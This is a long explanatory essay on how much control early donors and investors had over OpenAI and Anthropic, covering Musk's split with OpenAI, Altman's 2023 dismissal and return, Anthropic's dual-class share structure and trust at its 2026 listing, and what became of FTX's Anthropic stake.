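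By mid-2017 the founders had realised how much computing power they would need. Sutskever thought artificial general intelligence might take nearly $10 billion of hardware, far more than donors were likely to give. Musk and the other founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, but then disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half of the shares, and initially appoint four directors, against three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together. As the board grew to 16 people, his four seats would fall to 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. PBS reported that at the trial in 2026 he again said his control would be diluted, and compared this with the fall in his stake in Tesla.

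Musk wanted the votes, but he played down their importance in the email that set out these terms. He wrote that in his experience there was "never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal".

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that the arrangement could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They feared that he would keep that control once it mattered, whatever his intentions at the time. Nine minutes later, he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with it as a charity. According to OpenAI, he then asked through an intermediary, Shivon Zilis, for two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for a certain period. Sutskever and Brockman never agreed, and privately discussed removing him from the board.

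Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and in February 2018 he left. OpenAI (2018) announced that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's own AI work, and that he would continue to donate. In the same announcement, OpenAI named Jaan Tallinn among its new donors but gave no amount. This is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report that Tallinn never put money into OpenAI, unless he pledged money that he did not pay or Semafor meant only investments.

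Musk was by far the largest donor, but he could not get his way by refusing to give more. The founders expected to need billions, far more than he was withholding, and thought they could get better terms from others. A shortage of money had helped push DeepMind towards Google, and Musk's withdrawal similarly added to the pressure on OpenAI to find a much larger backer, which turned out to be Microsoft.

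Open Philanthropy had the same problem on a smaller scale. By November 2017, Brockman thought OpenAI might need as much as $150 million for 2018, and Open Philanthropy's grant supplied $10 million a year. Musk complained that "dustin", presumably Dustin Moskovitz, had donated but did not show up.

### The for-profit arm and the departures

After Musk left, the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, the only one who had not helped found OpenAI. Karnofsky needed the votes of two of the other three to pass a proposal, and one to block it with a tie. A slightly larger version of this board oversaw OpenAI's most important change.

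In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, which could sell equity to investors and grant it to staff. OpenAI capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, at most 100 times for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. The charity's board governed the new company. In messages that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it.

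On paper, this was a much stronger safeguard than anything DeepMind's investors had. Karnofsky may have helped to design the safeguard, and it could be one of the precedents he had in mind when he spoke to Patel. But no public record shows how he argued or voted. If he opposed the change, he failed to stop it, and if he supported it, we can't tell whether his seat would have let him stop it.

The new structure also gave some people a reason to resist the board. Staff now held stakes that would lose value if the directors slowed the company down. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. That is more than 400 times the Open Philanthropy grant. Microsoft also provided the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The directors kept their legal powers, but the company came to depend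 on people who did not answer to them.

Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI lost some of the people there who were most worried about safety, including the ones Karnofsky knew best, and his board seat gave him no way to make them stay. He also left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start a competitor.

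Karnofsky's share of the votes had already fallen from a quarter to a ninth, because the board had grown to nine members in 2021. Helen Toner, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year, and by some accounts Karnofsky had endorsed her. But Open Philanthropy does not seem to have had a lasting right to a seat. Some people who work on AI safety think the grant was reasonable and the mistake was not trying harder to keep the seat.

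### The removal of Altman

Three directors left during 2023 and were not replaced. One was Zilis, who OpenAI says stepped down as Musk prepared to launch a rival. The departures reduced the board to six, so four people could form a majority. On 17 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

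Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. All four votes were needed, since one fewer would have left the board tied at best. Musk had been wrong about that in 2017. If Karnofsky did help Toner onto the board, the grant had an effect there six years after Open Philanthropy made it.

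The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and nobody could outvote them, but he was back within five days. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, recanted that decision and signed too (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, they included the removal of the old board and approval of the new one by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

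If the directors had held out and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have kept building the same kind of models on Microsoft's computers, inside an ordinary company with no charity above it. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI's name and existing technology, but with few staff. Anyone who had joined the board to make AI safer could reasonably have thought this was worse than having Altman back, which helps explain why the majority gave way. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive therefore depends on whether the organisation can carry on afterwards.

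Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it. The staff could believably threaten to leave, because a rich company had promised to hire them all. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever had a stake in the company too, but Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had none, because OpenAI's rules required a majority of the board to hold no equity. The rule was meant to keep their judgement independent, but it also gave the three different incentives from almost everyone they needed to persuade.

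One could instead blame the directors, who gave the staff almost no explanation, had no agreed successor whom employees would accept, and told Microsoft only just before the announcement. Better preparation might have kept more people on the board's side. I doubt it would have been enough by itself, given how easily the staff could move, but we can't be sure from a single case.

The episode also did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because they worried about product safety or the pace of development. A fight over a risky release might have ended differently, since employees who would quit to save their chief executive might not quit over a delay of a few months. It might also have ended the same way if the delay had cost them enough.

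### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed changing its structure again. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, would not accept the plan as proposed, so OpenAI had to negotiate. In 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and an equity stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

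Early donations helped create something very valuable, but it belongs to the foundation, and the donors have no say in how the foundation spends it. They also had no vote on the restructuring. The officials who changed the restructuring plan had given OpenAI nothing. They could bargain because the law allowed them to challenge the plan in court, and neither the staff nor Microsoft could take away that power by leaving.

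Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024 as a donor who had given to the charity as recently as 2019, accusing it of breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, among other things, according to Fortune. When a later version of the suit reached trial in Oakland in April 2026, his lawyers argued that his $38 million had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke it by turning into a business. He sought up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions.

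The documents helped both sides. Musk had agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 and had even registered a company for it, which made it hard for him to claim that he had always opposed the idea. But Brockman had written in his notes that converting the charity without Musk would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". Brunson, a legal commentator whom Fortune (2026) interviewed before the trial, thought the case would be weak unless OpenAI had explicitly promised Musk never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Charities may own profitable companies as long as they don't distribute the profits to shareholders of their own.

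On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. His companies X Corp and SpaceXAI have a separate case against OpenAI, which concerns competition between chatbots, not his donations. It goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

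The verdict does not settle whether a donor who sued in time could hold a lab to its founding purpose. Such a claim would be much easier to make with a written condition, such as a requirement that OpenAI return the money if it gave up certain safeguards. Open Philanthropy's published terms contain no such condition. In 2017 it was relying on Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which he held for about four years.

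## What say do Anthropic's safety-minded early backers have?

The structure with which Anthropic went public in November 2026 leaves early shareholders with almost no formal power. Tallinn and Moskovitz did not take board seats, even though they invested when the company was a few months old and needed their money, which is when an investor should have the most influence. Their investments did make them part-owners, because Anthropic was a company from the beginning, whereas donors to OpenAI could not buy shares in it.

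### The Series A

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn, among others, for investment in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz. Anthropic announced the $124 million round on 28 May. By then at least eleven people had left OpenAI for the company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and James McClave of Infotech.

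Anthropic said it would spend the money on computing-intensive research to develop large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. The announcement also listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first showed many people what a large language model could do, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. The backers therefore knew they were funding large models built by people who were unusually good at making AI more capable, and were betting that those people would also take more care than most.

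There is no firm valuation for the round, so the fraction of the company that the five investors bought is uncertain. Young companies often sell about a fifth of their shares at this stage. If Anthropic did the same, the group was well short of a majority even in 2021, and dilution has shrunk every holding since. Tallinn invested again in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among the investors in that round.

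### What a board observer can do

Moskovitz served as a board observer, according to a New York Times article of 19 November 2026 quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is less clear whether Tallinn had the same role. He has said that he did not want a board seat, but that would not have prevented him from being an observer.

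A board observer would normally receive the same papers as the directors. If the board were discussing when to release a new model, he might learn the planned date, the safety test results and the expected revenue before the public does. He could ask why the company had skipped a test, and a good question might change a director's mind, but he could not propose a delay or vote for one. The company can usually ask him to leave while the directors take legal advice or discuss a matter in which he has a conflict of interest.

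Unlike a director, an observer generally has no duty to serve the company, so he can put the public first. But he has normally promised to keep what he hears confidential. If he thinks a release is reckless and the directors disagree, he can keep arguing in private or criticise the company publicly without disclosing his best evidence.

Moskovitz and Tuna also had a less direct link to the board. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, was an Anthropic director until 2024. He owed his duty to Anthropic, not to the couple, and there is no public record of how he voted.

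Investors' one guaranteed seat on Anthropic's board went to Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark Capital, an ordinary venture capital firm. Anthropic announced that she had become a director with its Series C in 2023. She was still on the board in early October 2026, when the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* described its makeup (loops, 2026). Holders of ordinary shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares, the kind that funding rounds usually create, had elected Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect the other four directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

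The Trust had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors, a majority, but it had gone months without replacing Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei would have won a vote that split the board along those lines.

### Who controls Anthropic now

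Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out its structure as a public company, with five classes of share that differ in their economic and voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
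| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Tallinn presumably holds Class A shares, since he is not a business partner of the kind Class N is mainly for. When Anthropic puts a question to its shareholders, the founders first decide among themselves how to cast the single Class F share, which settles the result because it carries 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that owners of Class A shares will usually be unable to change a result, "regardless of how they vote".

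There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). With all seven founders voting yes or no, this could not happen, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure. The Class F share also disappears if the number of founders in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company's stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could do so without losing control of the general vote.

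Shareholders elect only three of the seven directors in the general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), which cites the final prospectus. The Trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, without shareholder involvement, after notifying a committee of the board. They can serve any number of one-year terms.

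When Anthropic filed its S-1, the Trust had one vacancy and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. The backgrounds Lichtenberg lists support him, since none of the four became known for working on the risks of advanced AI. They may still be good judges of directors, and financially disinterested people are easier to find among economists than among AI researchers.

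The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it can affect a model's release mainly by choosing directors who will ask about it. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also agree if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' AI already posing much the same risk (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

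As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders can also overrule the Trust, Anthropic's main safeguard, if they have the employees on their side. On that reading, the early outside investors are not among the people who could together override it.

### What a one per cent stake can do

An early backer who owns 1% of all Anthropic's stock, as Schmidt does, would have about 0.75% of the general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all of it non-voting Class N stock, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds nearly 5% more in the same class. About a third of the stock therefore has no vote, so the backer's 1% makes up around 1.5% of the Class A shares, which carry just under half of the general vote. Even if every other Class A holder sided with the backer, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

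The backer could instead try to make the Trust do its job by enforcing the trust agreement in court. Outside shareholders can do this only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Sharma notes that the 10% calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. If the remaining shares are essentially all Class A, the group would need shares worth about $100 billion at a company value of $1.6 trillion. An early backer would have to recruit several of the world's largest investment funds.

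Delaware law offers an easier route. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Shareholders who own 2% of such a company can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Once the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Tallinn could almost certainly meet that threshold. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. A court would probably not rule against a board for releasing a model a few months earlier than a worried shareholder wanted.

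The listing also ended the preferred investors' right to elect a director on their own. Under the new arrangement, the founders control all three of the board seats that the Trust does not. Razavi or someone like her may stay on the board, but investors could no longer put her there against the founders' wishes.

Someone who trusts the founders may welcome this arrangement, because public shareholders who want faster profits are as powerless as shareholders who want Anthropic to slow down. How well it serves an early backer therefore depends almost entirely on whether that backer judged the founders correctly in 2021.

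### Did the early backers make this structure possible?

There is a reasonable case that Tallinn and Moskovitz helped by leaving Anthropic's founders room to experiment with its governance. A company a few months old usually has to accept much of what its lead investor wants. An ordinary venture capital firm leading the Series A might have demanded a board seat and vetoes, and might later have refused to let a group of unpaid outsiders choose most of the directors. Tallinn wanted no seat. He and Moskovitz were also worried about AI, so they had less reason than most investors to object when Anthropic limited shareholders' power.

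The case that Tallinn and Moskovitz designed the structure is much weaker. When Anthropic announced its Series B in 2022, Daniela Amodei said the company was focusing on having the right "culture and governance" as it grew, which suggests its leaders were still working on governance a year after the Series A. They created the Trust in 2023, and the Class F share came only with the listing. No published letters or minutes show Tallinn or Moskovitz proposing any of it.

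Investors with no particular interest in safety, such as Amazon and Google, also took shares without votes, even though they put in far more money than the early backers. Limits on shareholders' votes are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors who badly want to own a stake in a company will often give up their votes, so Anthropic might have obtained much the same structure from purely commercial backers by 2026.

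It would have been harder in 2021, when the company had no revenue and investors were less eager. The early backers' tolerance could have mattered most then, because other investors might have demanded vetoes that somebody would later have used against the Trust. This is plausible but depends on a guess about who else would have led the round and on what terms.

If the backers did help with the design, they left themselves no special role in it, possibly on purpose. The Trust is supposed to work because its trustees gain nothing when Anthropic makes money, and an investor who insisted on choosing them would undermine that. A safety-minded investor who believed in the idea had a good reason to give up power, even though they would have none left if the founders or trustees later disappointed them.

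### Moskovitz and Tuna's change of mind

According to the Times article, Moskovitz donated to OpenAI but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Anthropic, which he helped get started, was supposed to be different.

In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their entire Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the shares on the public market, but he would not name the nonprofit. They could not have known at the time of the transfer how much the stake would grow. By the time of the listing, well over a year later, it would have been worth billions of dollars.

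The transfer addresses the criticism that the couple stood to get richer if Anthropic moved fast, but it is unclear who now decides what to do with the shares. A charity cannot hand the money back to its donors, but donors often sit on the boards of the foundations they create or advise them on grants. If Moskovitz and Tuna have such a role, they can still influence when the nonprofit sells the shares and what it does with the proceeds. If they don't, they also gave up whatever small influence the shares carried. The transfer may also have saved tax.

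The transfer was not an exit in Albert Hirschman's sense either, because Anthropic lost no money and the stake only changed owners. Moskovitz instead used what Hirschman called voice. He wrote several social media posts about his fear that Anthropic, and AI in general, were advancing too quickly for society to control. Then, for the day of the listing, he gave the Times a statement: "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

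This is a request about the pace of AI development. It does not mention the date of the share sale, and it is not evidence that Moskovitz tried to delay the listing. A request for slower AI is easy to confuse with a request for a later listing because he spoke on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and because the sale gave the company much more money to speed up its work. But someone could want slower AI without objecting to the listing, or could object to the listing mainly because of pressure from public shareholders.

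### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026) puts the public offering at $81.3 billion and an accompanying private sale to companies at $26 billion. Including the extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy, the total was nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the offering, so most early investors' gains were still unrealized.

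The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed the day at $97.17. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the closing valuation as $1.27 trillion, while *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion, and the two sales added about 1.3 billion. At $97.17 each, 18.3 billion shares are worth nearly $1.8 trillion. The price fell to $88.91 the next day.

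Tallinn's share of this is uncertain. Forbes.kz says Anthropic made him a billionaire, but that would not take a large stake. At a company value of $1.6 trillion, a 0.0625% stake would be worth $1 billion.

Schmidt's tens of millions of dollars in the same round became a stake worth some $16 billion at that value. That is about 800 times his investment if he put in $20 million, or about 180 times if he put in $90 million. At those rates, $10 million of Series A shares would now be worth between $1.8 billion and $8 billion. This rough estimate assumes that Schmidt neither bought nor sold shares later, and it excludes what Tallinn bought in the Series B. Tallinn's stake could easily be worth several billion dollars, but only if he invested on something like this scale and kept his shares.

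### What changed when the backers objected?

Tallinn and Moskovitz have both publicly called for the frontier labs to slow down. Tallinn did so through the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which proposed a six-month pause only for systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later, Anthropic announced its Series C and described new products. Neither contradicted the letter, and Anthropic may not have been ready to train anything beyond GPT-4 at the time. But no leading lab, including Anthropic, announced a pause, although Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, had led Anthropic's first funding round.

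If Moskovitz wants all the labs to slow down together, Anthropic agrees with him up to a point, but it has refused to slow down on its own. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but considers the other parts of an approach called "Pacing the Frontier" useful only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic plans to use its AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

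Amodei denies that this amounts to racing. Huamani reports that in a CNBC interview on the day of the listing, he called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. Anthropic, he said, had chosen to drive at perhaps 90 and to use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. In that comparison, the company is still going 50% faster than before. This will not reassure people who think 60 was already too fast, though those who expect competitors to drive at 200 may think it generous.

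Anthropic doesn't need anything from either backer to keep going. In 2021, a refusal from Tallinn might have delayed the company or sent it to a different kind of investor. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion over the following twelve months, 570 times the whole Series A, with nearly all of the money going to computing power and infrastructure.

Their contracts give Anthropic's suppliers more to bargain with than its early backers have, even though the suppliers' shares carry no votes. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought Class N shares in the private sale, and all five supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some suppliers' agreements govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier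 has used them to pressure the company. A supplier still could, and early backers with voting shares have no comparable contract.

The backers may have had more private influence than the public record suggests. Anthropic says that its safety assessments can lead it to delay a model, restrict who may use it or keep it from general release. Moskovitz, Muehlhauser or Tallinn may have helped persuade the company to adopt these practices, or to apply them strictly in a particular case. But the founders left OpenAI over safety before any of these investors bought shares, so Anthropic might well have done the same without them. A decision that changed because one of them objected would be evidence of their influence, but neither the company nor the investors have published an example.

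Anthropic's own staff are probably better placed than its early backers to change its course. They build the models, and their Class E shares give them a vote on some matters. The events at OpenAI in 2023 also showed how much employees can achieve when most of them threaten to leave together. A single resignation has less effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His message started conversations across the industry about how fast AI was advancing, according to Huamani, but Anthropic went public two months later.

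## What became of FTX's stake in Anthropic?

Sam Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's largest early backer. His businesses paid $500 million for their shares, about four times what Anthropic raised in its Series A. By the time Anthropic went public, he was in prison for fraud, and the administrators of his bankrupt exchange, FTX, had sold every share to repay its customers.

### Alameda, FTX and the Future Fund

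Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT and then worked for Jane Street, a large trading firm. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which made its first profits by buying cryptocurrency on one market and selling it for more on another. Two years later he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and cryptocurrency to trade. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion at its peak, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026).

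Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to give the money away. This idea, known as "earning to give", came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that his fortune was at one point estimated at more than $22 billion and that he had committed to giving all of it away.

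FTX should have kept customer deposits separate from Alameda's trading, but it secretly sent them to Alameda, which spent them on risky trades, start-ups, houses and political donations. According to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*, Bankman-Fried also used FTX's own digital token as collateral. If people lost confidence in FTX, that collateral would lose value just as customers were asking for their money back. In November 2022 a report about Alameda's balance sheet started a run on the exchange and exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts.

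The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for giving to AI safety, opened in February 2022, four months after he invested in Anthropic. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, less than a third of what he had put into Anthropic. Only part of this was for AI safety. Kahn lists $10 million for HelixNano, a start-up working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine, $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million for Longview, which advises donors. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, also advised Longview.

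### What FTX bought

Accounts date FTX's investment in Anthropic to either 2021 or 2022, and both are right in a sense. FTX invested the money on 5 October 2021, according to Protos' *Anthropic gamble could save FTX customers from total ruin*. The crypto news site Unchained identifies the buyer as an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay. According to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), the $500 million then converted into preferred shares in the Series B, which Anthropic announced in 2022.

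Before Anthropic released Claude, Clifton Bay received 44,539,240 shares in the company at $11.2261 each, a total of $500 million. Huxiu puts Clifton Bay's initial stake at 13.56%, which would value Anthropic at about $3.7 billion.

It is less certain whether the shares carried votes. The court papers describe them as Series B preferred stock, which can come with or without votes. Anthropic's announcement mentions no board seat for Bankman-Fried, although FTX supplied 86% of the round's $580 million. If Anthropic raised that much from one investor without giving him a seat, it could probably have withheld votes too. Even with votes, a 13.56% stake would have been far too small to control the company.

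Bankman-Fried had moved in the same circles as Dario Amodei and shared his worries about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). By the standards of the time, he was an ideal investor for a safety-minded lab because he was very rich, took the risks seriously and had promised to give his money away. Prosecutors later found that the $500 million invested in Anthropic was stolen from FTX's customers.

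At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, the defence wanted to cite Anthropic's rising value as proof of his good business judgement. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude the evidence. FTX's customers had not agreed to buy the shares, whatever they were worth, and would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed. The jury convicted him on seven counts, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

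### The sales of 2024

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which holds the company's remaining assets for its creditors, tried to sell the Anthropic shares in June 2023 but stopped. In February 2024 it asked the court for permission to try again. By then dilution had reduced FTX's stake to 7.84%, counting shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. The estate wanted to sell while investors were enthusiastic about AI and before another funding round diluted the stake further.

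Some customers objected that FTX had bought the shares with their money. They dropped their opposition on condition that they could later claim the proceeds, and Judge John Dorsey approved the sale on 22 February.

The estate first sold about two-thirds of the shares to around two dozen buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which the government of Abu Dhabi owns. It bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, according to DatacenterDynamics. That is 37% as many shares as FTX had bought for the same amount. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, spent almost $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Grigera Naón also names the Ford Foundation as a buyer. Her article says Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, but that is roughly what all the buyers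 paid in both sales.

About two months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, paid about $135 million for 4.5 million shares. The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, a profit of more than $800 million on an investment made with stolen money.

The shares went for about $30 each in both sales, which valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion. Reuters had reported in December 2023 that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of $18.4 billion. The estate therefore sold at a slight discount to that valuation, which is normal for a large block of unlisted shares.

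### What the stake would be worth now

Estimates of what FTX's stake would have been worth in late 2026 range from about $30 billion to $117.6 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculates the highest figure as 7.84% of a $1.5 trillion valuation, but this ignores dilution after early 2024.

Basis Desk reports that FTX's stake in Anthropic would have been worth $43.28 billion at the close of the first day's trading, when the share price was $97.17. At that price, FTX's 44.5 million shares would have been worth $4.33 billion. The published figure is ten times higher, so Basis Desk must have assumed that Anthropic later split each share into ten. Such a split would leave every holder's percentage unchanged.

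The assumption of a ten-for-one split is reasonable. If 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of the company in early 2024, it had about 568 million shares. After the listing it had about 18.3 billion. Without a split, the stake would have fallen from 7.84% to 0.24%, which is implausible for a company whose value was rising so fast. With a ten-for-one split, it would have fallen to about 2.4%, which is still heavy dilution but much more believable.

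| Date | Price per share | Shares | Percentage of Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $11.23 | 44.5 million | 13.56% | $500 million |
| Two sales in 2024 | About $30 | 44.5 million | 7.84% | $1.34 billion |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $83 | 445 million, assuming a ten-for-one split | 2.4% | $37.0 billion |
| Close on 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | 445 million, same assumption | 2.4% | $43.3 billion |
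| Close on 20 November 2026 | $88.91 | 445 million, same assumption | 2.4% | $39.6 billion |

At the listing price, the stake would have been worth 74 times what FTX paid, nearly 28 times what the estate received, and more than four times the $8 billion shortfall. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling so early.

The criticism of the sale is unfair. FTX's customers had been waiting for their money since 2022, and an administrator who kept a large stake in one private company would have put that money at risk again. Waiting would not have helped AI safety either. A bankrupt company pays its creditors first and its owners next, so none of the extra $36 billion would have gone to the charities Bankman-Fried had promised to support.

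### What happened to the grants

When the Future Fund's leaders resigned, they said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for their grants. Organisations that had hired people or planned projects expecting a grant that never came had to find the money elsewhere or give up the work.

Grants that ran over several years were especially vulnerable. Another of the family's charities had promised $5 million to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. ProPublica received the first part in February 2022, but the charity put the 2023 and 2024 payments on hold.

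Some organisations also risked losing money they had already received. American bankruptcy law can let an estate reclaim gifts that an insolvent donor made in the two years before it filed, even if the recipient knew of nothing wrong. FTX filed in November 2022, so every grant the Future Fund had paid fell within that period. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return its FTX donations, according to Protos. The total that safety organisations returned is unclear.

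Anthropic was much safer than the charities because it had given FTX shares in exchange for the $500 million, and the estate could recover the money by selling them. A charity that had spent its grant on salaries had given FTX nothing the estate could sell. Anthropic therefore kept its money, while at least one major charity had to pay its donations back.

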